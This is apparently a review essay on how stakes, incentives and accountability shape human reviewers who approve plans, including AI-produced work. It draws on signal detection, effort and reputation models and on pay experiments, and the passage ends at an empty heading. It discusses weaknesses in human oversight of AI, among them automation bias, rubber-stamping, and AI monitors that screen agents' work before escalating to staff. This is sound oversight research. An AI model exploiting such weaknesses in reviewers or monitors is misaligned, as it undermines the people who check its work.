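# Stakes, Accountability and Incentives in Laboratory and Real-World Approval Decisions

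## What an approval study asks of people, and what an approval job adds

An approval decision is a choice to let a proposed action, document, product or plan go ahead, to stop it, or to send it back. Building inspectors, journal editors and loan officers make such decisions daily, and a growing number of people make them about work produced by artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the evidence on how well reviewers catch flaws in that work comes from paid tasks in which a mistake costs the participant almost nothing. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) describes one such study, in which people planned trips with the help of an AI system. They earned £8 an hour plus 20 pence per accurate answer, and averaged £8.44 an hour, so accurate answers added only about 44 pence to their hourly pay.

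An official who approves a planning application works under different conditions from a study participant. The official's name goes on the approval, a superior or a court may later ask for the reasons, and people who never met the official live with the result. These conditions might lead a reviewer to catch more flaws, but they might also lead the reviewer to defer to others or approve whatever arrives. A study task that pays pence cannot by itself show which effect they have.

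### Stakes, incentives and accountability

The stakes of a decision are how much depends on it, and they can differ between the person deciding and the people affected. A benefits officer who wrongly stops a payment may suffer nothing while the claimant goes hungry. A study can raise the stated stakes for the people affected without changing the reviewer's. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), 905 online participants decided whether a human or an AI worker should do each of 63 tasks. A third of the tasks were labelled low stakes, a third medium and a third high, but participants earned $12 an hour whatever the label.

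An incentive is a reward or penalty for the reviewer that depends on what they do or how it turns out. The 20 pence and the prospect of dismissal are both incentives. Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's decision to someone who can reward or punish. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, break it down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. Software that pays a bonus for each right answer creates an incentive with hardly any accountability, because nobody asks the participant to justify the answer.

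It also matters whether the superior judges how the reviewer reached the decision (process accountability) or how the decision turned out (outcome accountability). Suppose an inspector checks the load calculations properly and approves a bridge design, but the bridge later cracks because of a fault no one could have foreseen. A superior who judges only the process has no reason to punish the inspector, while one who judges only the outcome holds the crack against them. Most organisations mix the two, as Patil, Vieider and Tetlock point out in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (2014).

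Outcome accountability punishes people for bad luck and encourages them to manipulate the measures they are judged by. Tetlock and Mellers cite the food company H. J. Heinz, where division managers earned bonuses only if profits rose on the previous year. The managers shifted the timing of shipments to produce those increases, at a cost to the firm. Process accountability can decline into a routine in which people complete every required step without examining anything.

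### Misses, false alarms and the approval threshold

A miss is approving flawed work, and a false alarm is refusing or returning sound work. How often a reviewer makes each error depends partly on prevalence, the share of reviewed items that are flawed. It also depends on the reviewer's sensitivity and approval threshold, which signal detection theory, psychology's standard account of decisions on ambiguous evidence, treats as separate properties. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell flawed from sound work. The approval threshold is how much suspicion the reviewer needs before refusing.

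The invented counts below show why the separation matters. Three reviewers each see the same 1,000 plans, of which 100 are flawed.

| Reviewer | Flawed plans stopped | Flawed plans approved (misses) | Sound plans sent back (false alarms) | Sound plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50 | 50 | 60 | 840 |
| Ben, as sensitive as Anna, with a lower threshold | 84 | 16 | 278 | 622 |
| Clara, more sensitive than Anna, with the same threshold | 84 | 16 | 60 | 840 |

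Ben and Clara miss equally few flaws, so counting only misses in an experiment would not reveal how they differ. Ben refuses plans on slighter suspicion and, as a result, sends 278 sound ones back to their makers. Clara is better at telling flawed plans from sound ones. The usual measure of this ability, or sensitivity, is d′, which is the gap between how suspicious flawed and sound work look on average, divided by the spread of those impressions. It is 1.5 for Anna and Ben and 2.5 for Clara.

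Tetlock and Mellers make the same point with an example of three equally skilled intelligence analysts who watch for countries building nuclear weapons and differ only in which error they fear more. They argue that unless accountability changes how analysts gather or process information, "all it can do is change the relative mix of errors." Changing the mix can still be worthwhile when a miss is catastrophic and a false alarm is only a nuisance. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the framework to people who oversee AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on it and describes how overseers gather cues until the evidence warrants stepping in.

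Automation bias is one of two recurring failures when people review a machine's work. Reviewers follow the machine's advice, or take the lack of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong, instead of checking other available evidence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which enforces data protection rules in the EU's own institutions, gives the example of 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms with scores suggested by an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggested score was wrong, regardless of their experience.

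Rubber-stamping is approving something without an examination that could have changed the decision. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish regulator AEPD, reproduces European data protection guidelines that warn organisations against a version of this, "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies a machine's output with no actual influence on the result, the law treats the decision as fully automated.

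Rubber-stamping and automation bias overlap, but each can occur without the other. A clerk who approves a colleague's forms without reading them is rubber-stamping even though no software is involved, and a reviewer who rejects a sound plan only because software flagged it shows automation bias without approving anything. A high approval rate doesn't prove either failure, because a careful reviewer will approve nearly all the work when nearly all of it is sound.

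### How studies pay their reviewers

Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 papers on human-AI decision-making, published up to November 2023, in which crowd workers (people recruited through online job platforms) made the decisions. Of these, 83 reported a base payment, 52 a bonus, and 47 both. That leaves 36 papers with base pay alone and five with a bonus alone. (The review lists 41 with base pay alone, which does not fit its other totals.) Eight papers said nothing about pay. So in more than a third of the papers, participants' reported pay did not depend on how carefully they worked.

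Bonuses usually depended on performance, which usually meant accuracy, though some were given just for finishing a survey or were awarded by lottery. The sums were small. One study paid $2.50 plus five cents for each correctly labelled review, and another paid five cents for each correct prediction and deducted two cents for each wrong one. A more generous scheme paid $1 for taking part and another $5 to anyone who got more than 65 percent right. Researchers mostly set these amounts by rule of thumb and didn't explain them, though a few cited the minimum wage or the platform's recommended rate.

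A bonus for each correct answer can reward checking in one study and approving everything unread in another, depending only on the share of plans that are flawed. In the table above, Anna judges 890 of the 1,000 plans correctly and Ben 706. Someone who approved every plan unread would be correct on 900 and collect a bigger bonus than either. If half the plans were flawed, that person would be correct on 500 and Anna on about 717.

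In 36 of the 97 papers, the researchers said why they used incentives, mainly to make the experiment more realistic or, in some cases, to "simulate stakes". Only 12 discussed how the incentives might have affected the results. A bonus in the methods section therefore shows that the researchers wanted participants to care, but few of these studies were set up to find out whether participants did.

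### What else separates a study from a job

Stakes are only one of the things that change when a reviewer moves from an experiment to an approval job, and several of the other changes could produce the same results.

The rarity of real flaws is probably the most troublesome difference. An experimenter plants flaws to have enough to count. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which used an AI model as the reviewer in its own tests, notes that in checking experiments the experimenter can set the error rate and tell the reviewer what it is. Officials aren't told the rate in their work. If only 10 of Anna's 1,000 plans were flawed, and her ability to spot flaws and her threshold for refusing stayed the same, she would stop five flawed plans and send back 66 sound ones, so more than nine in ten of her refusals would be wrong. A reviewer who is wrong that often may well start refusing less, for reasons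 unrelated to blame. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends planting simulated anomalies in live work to keep reviewers attentive, which in effect brings the laboratory's higher rate of flaws into the job.

Workload differs too, although studies can also demand fast decisions. Participants in an earlier version of the task-allocation study with the stakes labels had to make 63 decisions in an expected 15 to 20 minutes, or under 20 seconds each, but they finished in one sitting. A working reviewer's queue keeps refilling, and the reviewer often has other duties and a target for clearing it. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output as one of the things that undermine oversight, and the EDPS checklist includes a maximum quota per shift and no other tasks during review.

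Approval studies and approval jobs also differ in the expertise of the people involved. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) examined 22 peer-reviewed studies of whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Seven of the studies simulated the AI. Novices took part in 20, and people with experience of the subject or of AI took part in two. Experts know where flaws tend to occur, which should raise their sensitivity, but they have also seen many sound cases and may expect the next one to be sound. Comparisons of the same radiologists in the laboratory and at work remove this difference, but they are scarce.

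An experimenter knows the right answer to every item and can tell the participant at once. On the job, a flaw in an approved plan may surface years later or never, and a reviewer seldom finds out that a refused plan was sound. Reviewers therefore get less of the feedback that could improve their judgment. Tetlock and Mellers cite evidence that a single round of feedback can substantially improve how well people's confidence matches their accuracy.

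Participants in online studies generally decide alone, while officials have colleagues. A second reviewer can catch what the first missed, but each can also become less careful because the other is checking. Under the EDPS checklist, decisions with legal effects should have two independent reviewers. However, Gaube and colleagues examined a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that neither would feel responsible.

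Finally, a participant can refuse anything with a click, but many officials cannot. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Client advisers had formal authority to override it. According to the EDPS, they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to use that authority, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser who let a bad classification stand may have noticed the problem, but looks the same in the records as one who never read the file.

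Any of these differences could be mistaken for an effect of stakes. If hospital staff miss more errors than online participants do, fear of blame might explain it, but so might rarer errors or a longer queue. If they miss fewer, training is as plausible an explanation as conscience. A convincing test has to change only what the reviewer stands to gain or lose, and count false alarms as well as misses.

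### Care or cover

There are two competing predictions about what such a test would find. The first is that consequences make reviewers more careful. A reviewer who will have to answer for a miss reads more closely, looks for evidence against the proposal and thinks harder about what could go wrong, so sensitivity rises and Anna becomes more like Clara. Laboratory research on accountability gives this prediction some support. Patil and colleagues summarise experiments in which people who expected to explain their reasoning searched for information more thoroughly and gave better-calibrated probability judgments.

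The rival prediction is that reviewers who face consequences will look for the decision that is easiest to defend, and will care about the quality of the check only as far as somebody will inspect it. Which decision is easiest to defend depends on what their superiors notice. If superiors notice only disasters, it is safest to refuse a lot, as Ben does. If they notice only delays and departures from the machine's recommendation, it is safest to approve. EDPS describes the second case, in which operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct.

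Patil and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the laboratory findings carry over. Most experiments on process accountability deliberately did not tell participants which procedures their evaluator favoured. Because participants could not guess what would please the evaluator, they thought the problem through. Organisations usually publish the approved procedure, so an employee can satisfy the evaluator by following it, even where it is defective. *Do the Right Thing* tested working professionals from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information. This is evidence that real professionals seek cover, although the meeting was staged and an advertisement, unlike a bridge design, has no hidden flaw to detect.

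The disagreement matters in practice to people who must approve plans from AI systems more capable than themselves. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that the drive behind AI is largely to produce better decisions than human experts could make. Regulators then ask humans to oversee those decisions. In a 1983 paper on industrial automation, which EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that an operator who cannot check the computer's working in real time can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If facing consequences makes reviewers more careful, organisations can improve their checking by giving each reviewer more to lose, as long as looking harder still reveals flaws. Once it doesn't, pressure can change only the reviewer's threshold for approval. A frightened reviewer may then send back many sound plans, or seek protection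 by agreeing with a system that everyone knows to be the better judge.

Some of these plans are hard to undo. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can make mistakes with irreversible results, and that checking only their outputs does not reliably catch the errors. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), AI monitors now do most of the review of agents' research work at the companies that build the most advanced models, and human staff handle what the monitors escalate or miss. As of November 2026, no one had published a test of how reliably those staff catch problems.

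## Theory: how a reviewer's own payoffs set effort and the approval threshold

In signal detection theory, the best approval threshold depends only on the ratio between the losses from wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting. In economic models of effort, a reviewer looks for flaws only if doing so is worth the effort, so the absolute size of the stakes matters too. Models of reputation show why even a reviewer who has spotted a problem may prefer to agree with a colleague or a machine. Together, these theories explain why higher stakes can increase detection, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

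### The threshold for refusing

Anna, the reviewer from the earlier example with a d′ of 1.5, has just read a plan. Given what she saw, she puts the probability that it is flawed at P. Approving it will cost her, on average, P times the cost of a miss, and refusing it will cost (1 − P) times the cost of a false alarm. She does best to refuse when approving is the more expensive choice, which is when

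P / (1 − P) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, state the same rule as a probability threshold. The reviewer should refuse when P is greater than the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs.

P combines how common flaws are with how this particular plan looks, and Bayes' rule pulls the two apart. The odds that a plan is flawed, once Anna has read it, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio, L. The odds beforehand are p / (1 − p), where p is the prevalence of flaws. L is how many times more often a flawed plan gives this impression than a sound one does. Substituting these into the rule gives the threshold:

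refuse when L > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 plans are flawed, so that p is 0.05 and (1 − p) / p is 19. Suppose also that a miss harms the public 100 times as much as a false alarm. The threshold is then 19 × 1/100, or 0.19, which means refusing a plan even when the evidence is about five times as likely for a sound plan as for a flawed one. Assume that Anna's suspicion of sound plans follows a bell curve centred on 0, and that her suspicion of flawed plans follows one of equal spread centred on d′ = 1.5. A likelihood ratio of L corresponds to a suspicion of ln(L)/d′ + d′/2, here −0.36. About 97% of flawed plans and 64% of sound ones lie above that point. Given those harms, it is worth sending back about 608 sound plans to stop 48 of the 50 flawed ones.

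Anna's losses from mistakes differ from the public's. Suppose she loses 2 from a miss, which means an awkward meeting, and 1 from a false alarm, which means an annoyed applicant. Her threshold is then 19 × 1/2, or 9.5. She now catches about 23% of the flaws and stops 1% of the sound work, although her ability to tell the two apart hasn't changed. The public loses about 3,880 per thousand plans from her choices, compared with 766 at the public's threshold.

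Multiplying both penalties by ten changes neither result, because the formula contains only their ratio. If Anna loses 20 for a miss and 10 for a false alarm, her threshold is still 9.5. A supervisor who wants her to catch 97% of flaws has to make a miss a hundred times worse for her than a false alarm. She won't reach that rate if the supervisor only tells her that the case is important or raises her rewards and penalties by the same factor.

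The threshold also depends on how common flaws are. If only 1% of plans were flawed, Anna's own payoffs would lead her to catch about 3% of the flaws. A reviewer guided by the public's payoffs would also be less suspicious than when flaws are more common, catching 78% of flaws and stopping 23% of sound work. Because a conscientious reviewer may be right to miss a larger share of flaws as they become rarer, a rising miss rate is poor evidence of complacency unless one also knows the consequences of the errors.

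### Whether looking is worth the effort

The formula assumes that Anna has already read the plan and that reading it took no effort. If she approved all 1,000 plans unread, she would lose 2 for each of 50 misses, or 100 in total. If she read them all and used her best threshold, she would lose about 77 from 39 misses and 12 from false alarms. Reading therefore reduces her loss by about 11, or 0.011 per plan. If the effort of reading a plan outweighs that gain, she does better to approve them all unread.

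The size of the stakes now matters. With both costs ten times higher, reading saves Anna 0.11 per plan. Suppose reading costs her 0.05. At the original stakes she approves everything unread, and at the higher stakes she reads and catches 23% of the flaws. Raising the stakes tenfold again would not lead her to catch more flaws unless closer reading would improve her d′. An experiment on Anna could therefore find a large effect of stakes or none, depending on the stakes it starts from.

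Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, build effort into a model of people who receive AI advice. They adapted it from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, who wanted to train AI systems for teamwork and needed a description of when a person would rely on one. The person sees the AI's answer along with its probability of being right, P_AI. They can accept the answer, or set it aside and solve the task alone, with a probability P_H of being right. A correct final answer earns γ and a wrong one loses β. Solving alone also costs effort worth λ, whether or not it succeeds. The average payoffs are:

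accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

solve alone: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Solving alone therefore gains (P_H − P_AI) × (γ + β) and costs λ. The person accepts when the gain is no bigger than the cost, and rearranging gives

accept if P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a reviewer working alone would be right 95% of the time. The effort of working alone costs the reviewer the equivalent of £0.01, and there is no penalty for errors. At a reward of £0.06, which Holstein and colleagues paid in the baseline condition of their experiment, working alone adds 0.05 × £0.06, or £0.003, to the reviewer's expected pay. That is less than the effort costs, so the reviewer accepts the AI's answer. At a reward of £6, working alone adds £0.30, so the reviewer does the work. If the reward is below £0.20, a fully informed and rational reviewer defers to the AI despite knowing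 that it is less accurate than they are.

If the same reviewer would be right only 60% of the time when working alone, accepting is best whatever the stakes. Working alone would take effort and produce more errors than accepting, and a larger reward increases the loss from each error.

Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for people who solve a task alone and get it right. A bonus of λ / P_H, about 1.05 pence for the reviewer who is right 95% of the time, exactly repays the effort on average, so the person works alone only when they are more accurate than the AI. To set the bonus, an employer would have to know the reviewer's effort cost and accuracy, which Holstein and colleagues acknowledge are hard to observe.

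The model lets a reviewer only "accept" or "solve alone", which leaves out the usual task of looking for a flaw. A building inspector who could never have designed the bridge may still notice that the calculations omit the weight of snow. Suppose the 60% reviewer can find half of the AI's errors by checking its answers, without spoiling any correct ones. Checking then raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, which is worth the effort when the stakes are high enough. The conclusion that a weaker reviewer should always defer therefore holds only for people who redo the work instead of inspecting it. Bansal and colleagues also assume that the human is equally accurate on every task and that the AI's stated confidence is correct, so their reviewer never learns anything from reading a particular answer.

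### Searching for a flaw

*Counting the Bandages* models checking as a search. If a draft contains a flaw, the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. A flaw the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, and one the reviewer misses loses c minutes later. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance of finding a flaw in that minute, multiplied by the c − R minutes saved, exceeds one minute. The reviewer should stop when the probability that an undiscovered flaw remains has fallen to κ / (c − R).

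In the paper's example, finding a flaw takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an escaped flaw does harm equivalent to 600 minutes of work. The reviewer should stop checking once the chance that a flaw remains falls to 5/590, or about 0.85%. That takes about nine minutes if 5% of the AI's drafts are flawed and less than a minute if 1% are, and in both cases 0.85% of drafts go through with a flaw. A more accurate AI therefore saves review time but doesn't improve the finished work until its error rate falls below 0.85%, when the reviewer stops checking.

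Other people may bear most of the 600 minutes. If the reviewer personally bears only 60 of them, the stopping point is 5/50, or 10%, and a reviewer of drafts that are flawed 5% of the time won't check at all. A reviewer who bears 6,000 minutes checks for about 20 minutes and catches 98% of the flaws. This is the theory's clearest argument for giving reviewers more to lose, but it depends on flaws being quick enough to find. If finding one took 100 minutes on average, the stopping point for a reviewer who bore all 600 minutes would be about 17%, and the rational reviewer would again approve the 5% drafts unread. The model also assumes that whatever the reviewer finds is a real flaw, so it can't show whether pressure makes people refuse sound work.

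A reviewer's effort depends as much on beliefs as on payoffs. A reviewer who thinks the AI errs less often than it does will check too little, however much they stand to lose. The paper tested this with an AI model reviewing drafts containing nine figures each. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the AI reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it had the true rate. This result is not direct evidence about how people review.

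*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker's payoffs separately from those of the institution that employs them. In its numerical example, success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the institution, while failure loses them 6 and 12 respectively. The worker's effort also reduces the institution's payoff by only 30% as much as it reduces the worker's own. The worker chooses whether to delegate a task to an AI system and how thoroughly to verify the result, and often verifies less than the institution would like. For any given level of verification, the worker's payoff is linear in the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A slight improvement in the AI can therefore make a worker switch abruptly from doing the work personally to delegating it with little or no verification. Some workers then produce worse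 results for the institution, even though the AI improved and nobody misjudged anything.

### Paying for vigilance when errors are rare

A reward for each correct result mostly pays reviewers for the AI's accuracy. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a reviewer whose effort the employer can't observe. In a simple version of the model, a reviewer who puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a fraction e of the AI's errors at a cost of e²/2. If the employer pays r for each correct output and the AI errs with probability p, an extra unit of effort earns the reviewer r × p, so the reviewer chooses e = r × p.

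To have half the errors caught, the employer must offer a reward of 5 when the AI errs 10% of the time, 50 when it errs 1% of the time and 500 when it errs 0.1% of the time. Nearly all of that money is paid for answers the AI got right by itself. Yin and colleagues prove that if a risk-neutral reviewer receives a fixed payment per correct output, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes, such as bonuses for reaching a target and random spot checks of ordinary work, may slow this growth, but the required pay still rises without limit as p falls if it depends only on whether outputs are correct.

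Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon had earlier described a version of this problem as the human-AI contracting paradox. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their conclusion that a rational manager might choose a less reliable AI system because it keeps reviewers engaged, or might drop human review and accept occasional failures. Its advice includes using AI that is predictably weak at particular tasks, so that people know where to look for errors.

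Yin and colleagues allow payments but no fines, which limits how far their result applies to real jobs. If an employer could fine the reviewer 500 for each missed error, the reviewer of the 0.1% system would still catch half of the errors, and the fines would average only 0.25 per task. Dismissal and legal liability work somewhat like such fines, because they cost the employer little in an ordinary week but can ruin the person who is dismissed or held liable. The theory thus gives a reason to expect that blame could keep reviewers checking where bonuses can't, provided they take a remote chance of disaster seriously and can find the flaws.

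Yin and colleagues recommend planting errors. Suppose the employer secretly replaces the AI's output with a wrong one in a tenth of tasks and pays a bonus of 5 for each planted error that the reviewer corrects. The reviewer again chooses an effort of one half, however accurate the AI becomes, because the return on effort depends on the planted errors. The bonus averages 0.25 per task. The EDPS checklist recommends simulated anomalies to keep reviewers attentive, and this example adds a financial reason to use them. Reviewers must be unable to tell planted errors from ordinary work, or they will save their effort for the planted errors.

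### Reputation and the safety of agreement

In the models so far, a reviewer who finds a serious enough flaw has every reason to act on it, but concern for reputation can remove that reason. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their standing in the job market may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own.

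Two managers, Dora and Emil, decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either able and has useful private information, or not able and has information that is pure noise. Neither knows which type they are. The job market judges them by their decisions and by how the investment turns out. Dora invests, but Emil's information suggests that the investment will fail. In Scharfstein and Stein's account, able managers tend to see the same evidence and so make the same mistakes, so disagreement suggests that at least one of the pair isn't able. Emil does better to invest too, because if the project fails, he and Dora can still look like able people misled by the same evidence.

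Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that the copying can happen without shared mistakes. If Dora's and Emil's information is equally reliable, her good news and his bad news cancel out, and Emil is left with the belief everyone started with. If that belief was that success was more likely than failure, he is more likely to be proved right by investing, so he will invest even when a failure would lose much more than a success would earn.

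The same reasoning applies to approvals. Suppose 95% of plans are sound, a colleague has approved one, and an equally reliable second reviewer thinks it is flawed. The two opinions cancel, which leaves a 5% chance of a flaw. At the public's costs of 100 and 1, the second reviewer should refuse the plan, because the chance of a flaw is above the threshold of about 1%. A reviewer who wants above all to be proved right will approve it, because they will be right 19 times out of 20. In the threshold formula, this means setting the costs of the two errors equal. If Anna did this, she would catch 11% of the flaws.

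The result depends on what superiors can see. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes between observing an expert's decision and observing its consequence. In its numerical example, adapted here to review, half of the plans are flawed and half of the reviewers are able. An able reviewer recognises every flawed plan but can only guess about sound ones, while a weak reviewer guesses about all plans. Reviewers don't know their own ability and want their superior to think well of it. If they all follow their own impressions, five in eight verdicts are right.

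Suppose the superior expects honest verdicts, sees each one, and later learns whether the plan was flawed. Refusing a flawed plan raises the probability that the reviewer is able from one half to two thirds, while approving one proves that the reviewer is weak. Either verdict on a sound plan leaves that probability at one half. Refusing can only help, so reviewers refuse even plans they believe are sound. Everyone ends up giving the same verdict whatever they think, so only half of the verdicts are right and the superior learns nothing about who is able. If the superior could see only whether each verdict was right, reviewers would have no reason to depart from their own impressions, and accuracy would return to five in eight.

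In the example, observation distorts verdicts because ability helps reviewers more with one type of plan than the other. If ability helped equally with flawed and sound plans, and the two were equally common, reviewers would still give honest verdicts when observed. The result also does not count against process accountability, because the superior in Prat's model sees the verdict but not the reasons for it. In practice, organisations would struggle to record outcomes while hiding decisions, because they generally know who approved a plan.

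*Costly transparency*, by Fox and Van Weelden, shows that seeing the consequences of a decision can also do harm. It can push a career-minded expert toward the decision most likely to prove correct, which can hurt the people the expert serves when one error is much worse than the other. The same problem arose with the second reviewer above, who was right 19 times in 20 but should have refused.

### When the machine has already given its opinion

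McLaughlin and Spiess add a penalty for departing from a machine's recommendation and then being wrong. If a patient turns out to be ill, a doctor who skipped a test is in more trouble if the software recommended the test than if it recommended skipping it. The same may hold for judges who release defendants against a bail recommendation. The recommendation therefore helps by providing information, but it also moves the decision-maker's threshold, which doesn't help.

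Anna loses 2 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, so she refuses a plan when she thinks it is more than 33% likely to be flawed. Suppose she loses 3 more when she goes against the machine's advice and is wrong. If the machine has cleared the plan, she loses 4 for refusing a sound one, so she refuses only when she thinks a flaw is more than 4/6, or 67%, likely. If the machine has flagged the plan, she loses 5 for approving a flawed one, so she refuses when she thinks a flaw is more than 1/6, or 17%, likely. These probabilities already take the machine's advice into account, so her threshold moves only because she is protecting herself from the extra penalty.

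As the extra penalty grows, the reviewer follows the recommendation more often and relies less on what only they know. If the penalty is large enough, they depart from the recommendation only when certain. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that giving a recommendation can then lead to worse decisions than giving none. The distortion is greatest in doubtful cases, where a mistake is likely whatever the reviewer does and agreeing with the machine becomes the main consideration. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the machine give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, so the reviewer can decide without the penalty.

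This model fits the fear that the EDPS describes, of overriding a system that later proves correct. But it predicts that reviewers will hesitate to override clearances as well as flags, so a machine that flags more plans will lead reviewers to refuse more. Researchers who studied only cleared plans would see automatic approval, while those who studied only flagged plans would see automatic refusal.

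### Errors that nobody sees

A harmful approval can lead to a visible accident, but when a reviewer refuses a sound plan, nobody builds it, so nobody learns that it would have been fine. McLaughlin and Spiess note the same asymmetry in hiring, where a manager rarely suffers for rejecting a good applicant because nobody sees how the applicant would have performed. In medicine, a doctor who orders a needless test may irritate an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit.

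When superiors seldom discover wrongful refusals, the reviewer's average penalty for one is small, which lowers the threshold for refusing. If only one in 20 comes to light, Anna's average penalty for a false alarm falls from 1 to 0.05, and her threshold drops from 9.5 to 0.475. She now catches 89% of the flaws and stops 40% of the sound work. In a study that counted only misses, she would appear much more vigilant, though her d′ is still 1.5.

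Delay pushes the reviewer the other way, toward approval, and unlike a wrongful refusal it is always visible. If superiors dislike delay itself, every refusal penalizes the reviewer, even a correct one. If a penalty of 1 for each refusal is added to Anna's original penalties, she needs to be 67% sure of a flaw before refusing. If the added penalty is 2, equal to her penalty for a miss, she never refuses anything. She then has no reason to read what she reviews, and more skill would not change the outcome. Reducing the penalty for delay would then improve detection more than training her would.

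The table below gives the models' predictions when one thing changes and the rest stay the same. Higher "stakes" means that all the reviewer's own rewards and penalties rise in proportion, while effort stays equally burdensome. The reputation row extends the original models by treating the machine as Dora, the manager who decides first.

| Model | Stakes rise | Blame for misses rises | Blame for delay rises | Machine's accuracy rises |
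|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal detection threshold | No change | More refusals of both flawed and sound work | Fewer refusals of both | Fewer refusals, and a larger share of the remaining flaws gets through |
| Accept or solve alone (Holstein and colleagues) | More independent work if the reviewer is more accurate than the machine, otherwise no change | Same as for stakes, because the model prices all errors alike | More acceptance, if delay adds to the cost of working alone | More acceptance |
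| Search for a flaw (*Counting the Bandages*, Yin and colleagues) | More checking and fewer misses, if flaws are findable | Same as for stakes | Less checking | Less checking, unless rewards rise or the employer plants errors |
| Reputation (Scharfstein and Stein, Prat) | No change if only reputation counts | Outside the models | Outside the models | More agreement with the machine |
| Costly departures from advice (McLaughlin and Spiess) | No change | More refusals, especially of work the machine flagged if the blame is for ignoring it | More approvals, especially of work the machine cleared if the blame is for overruling it | More agreement, largely because the advice is more informative |

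## Laboratory experiments that change the pay

In the search model from the previous section, higher stakes lead a reviewer to check for longer, and longer checking finds more flaws. Laboratory researchers have tested for both effects by giving people the same task at different rates of pay. Large rewards tend to make people spend longer, but the extra time improves accuracy only on some tasks.

### When pay improves performance

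In *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people earned for doing well. Most often, average performance stayed the same. Where it changed, the researchers had usually introduced a reward where there had been none. Doubling an existing reward, or even multiplying it by 20, seldom produced a similar gain. But higher pay often made results less variable, probably because fewer participants answered carelessly. Camerer and Hogarth drew partly on studies they already knew, and they accept that readers may regard the review as an informed essay.

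Performance pay helps on tasks where more effort improves the result. In one experiment, Libby and Lipe showed people 28 internal controls that an auditor might look for in a company, such as a rule that staff deface spoiled cheques and keep them on file. Some participants received a flat $2, while others earned 10 cents for each control they remembered and could win a $5 bonus. The second group worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 controls on average, compared with 9.8 for the flat-pay group. When participants only had to recognise the controls in a list that included false ones, the incentive barely helped, with 16.3 correct against 15.8. By the same logic, a reviewer who must remember what to look for would gain more from trying harder than one who works from a checklist.

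Two other reviews that Camerer and Hogarth discuss are more relevant to approval work. Bonner, Young and Hastie found that pay often improved vigilance and detection, such as spotting typing errors, but had essentially no effect on problem-solving. Jenkins and colleagues combined 47 studies. Pay raised output in most of the 41 that measured quantity, but its effects were weak in the only six that measured quality. A bonus might therefore lead a reviewer to process more files without making better decisions.

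Pay can also lower accuracy, particularly when people have a good formula to follow. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked participants to predict which students had won honours. They supplied a formula that was right 70% of the time and warned that it was hard to beat. Participants who earned money for each correct prediction tended to abandon the formula and got 63% right, compared with 66% for those who earned nothing extra. (The review's table gives slightly different figures that point the same way.)

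In an experiment by Ashton, participants predicted companies' bond ratings from three financial measures. In some groups, the two best of 51 people won about $121 each in 1997 dollars. The prize raised the average number of correct ratings from 4.64 to 5.58 among participants who had only the measures. When participants also had a score to help them predict the ratings, the prize reduced the average from 6.38 to 6.04. People did better with the score whether or not they could win money, but those competing for the prize apparently became more willing to overrule the score without getting better at knowing when to. Rewarding reviewers for accuracy could likewise make them less accurate if the AI they review is usually more accurate than they are.

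Harsh penalties had a similar effect in an experiment by Hogarth and other colleagues, in which people learned to forecast a number from two clues. Money improved their forecasts when the scoring was lenient, but when the scoring punished errors severely, people with money at stake kept trying new approaches and did worse than those without.

### Rewards worth a month's income

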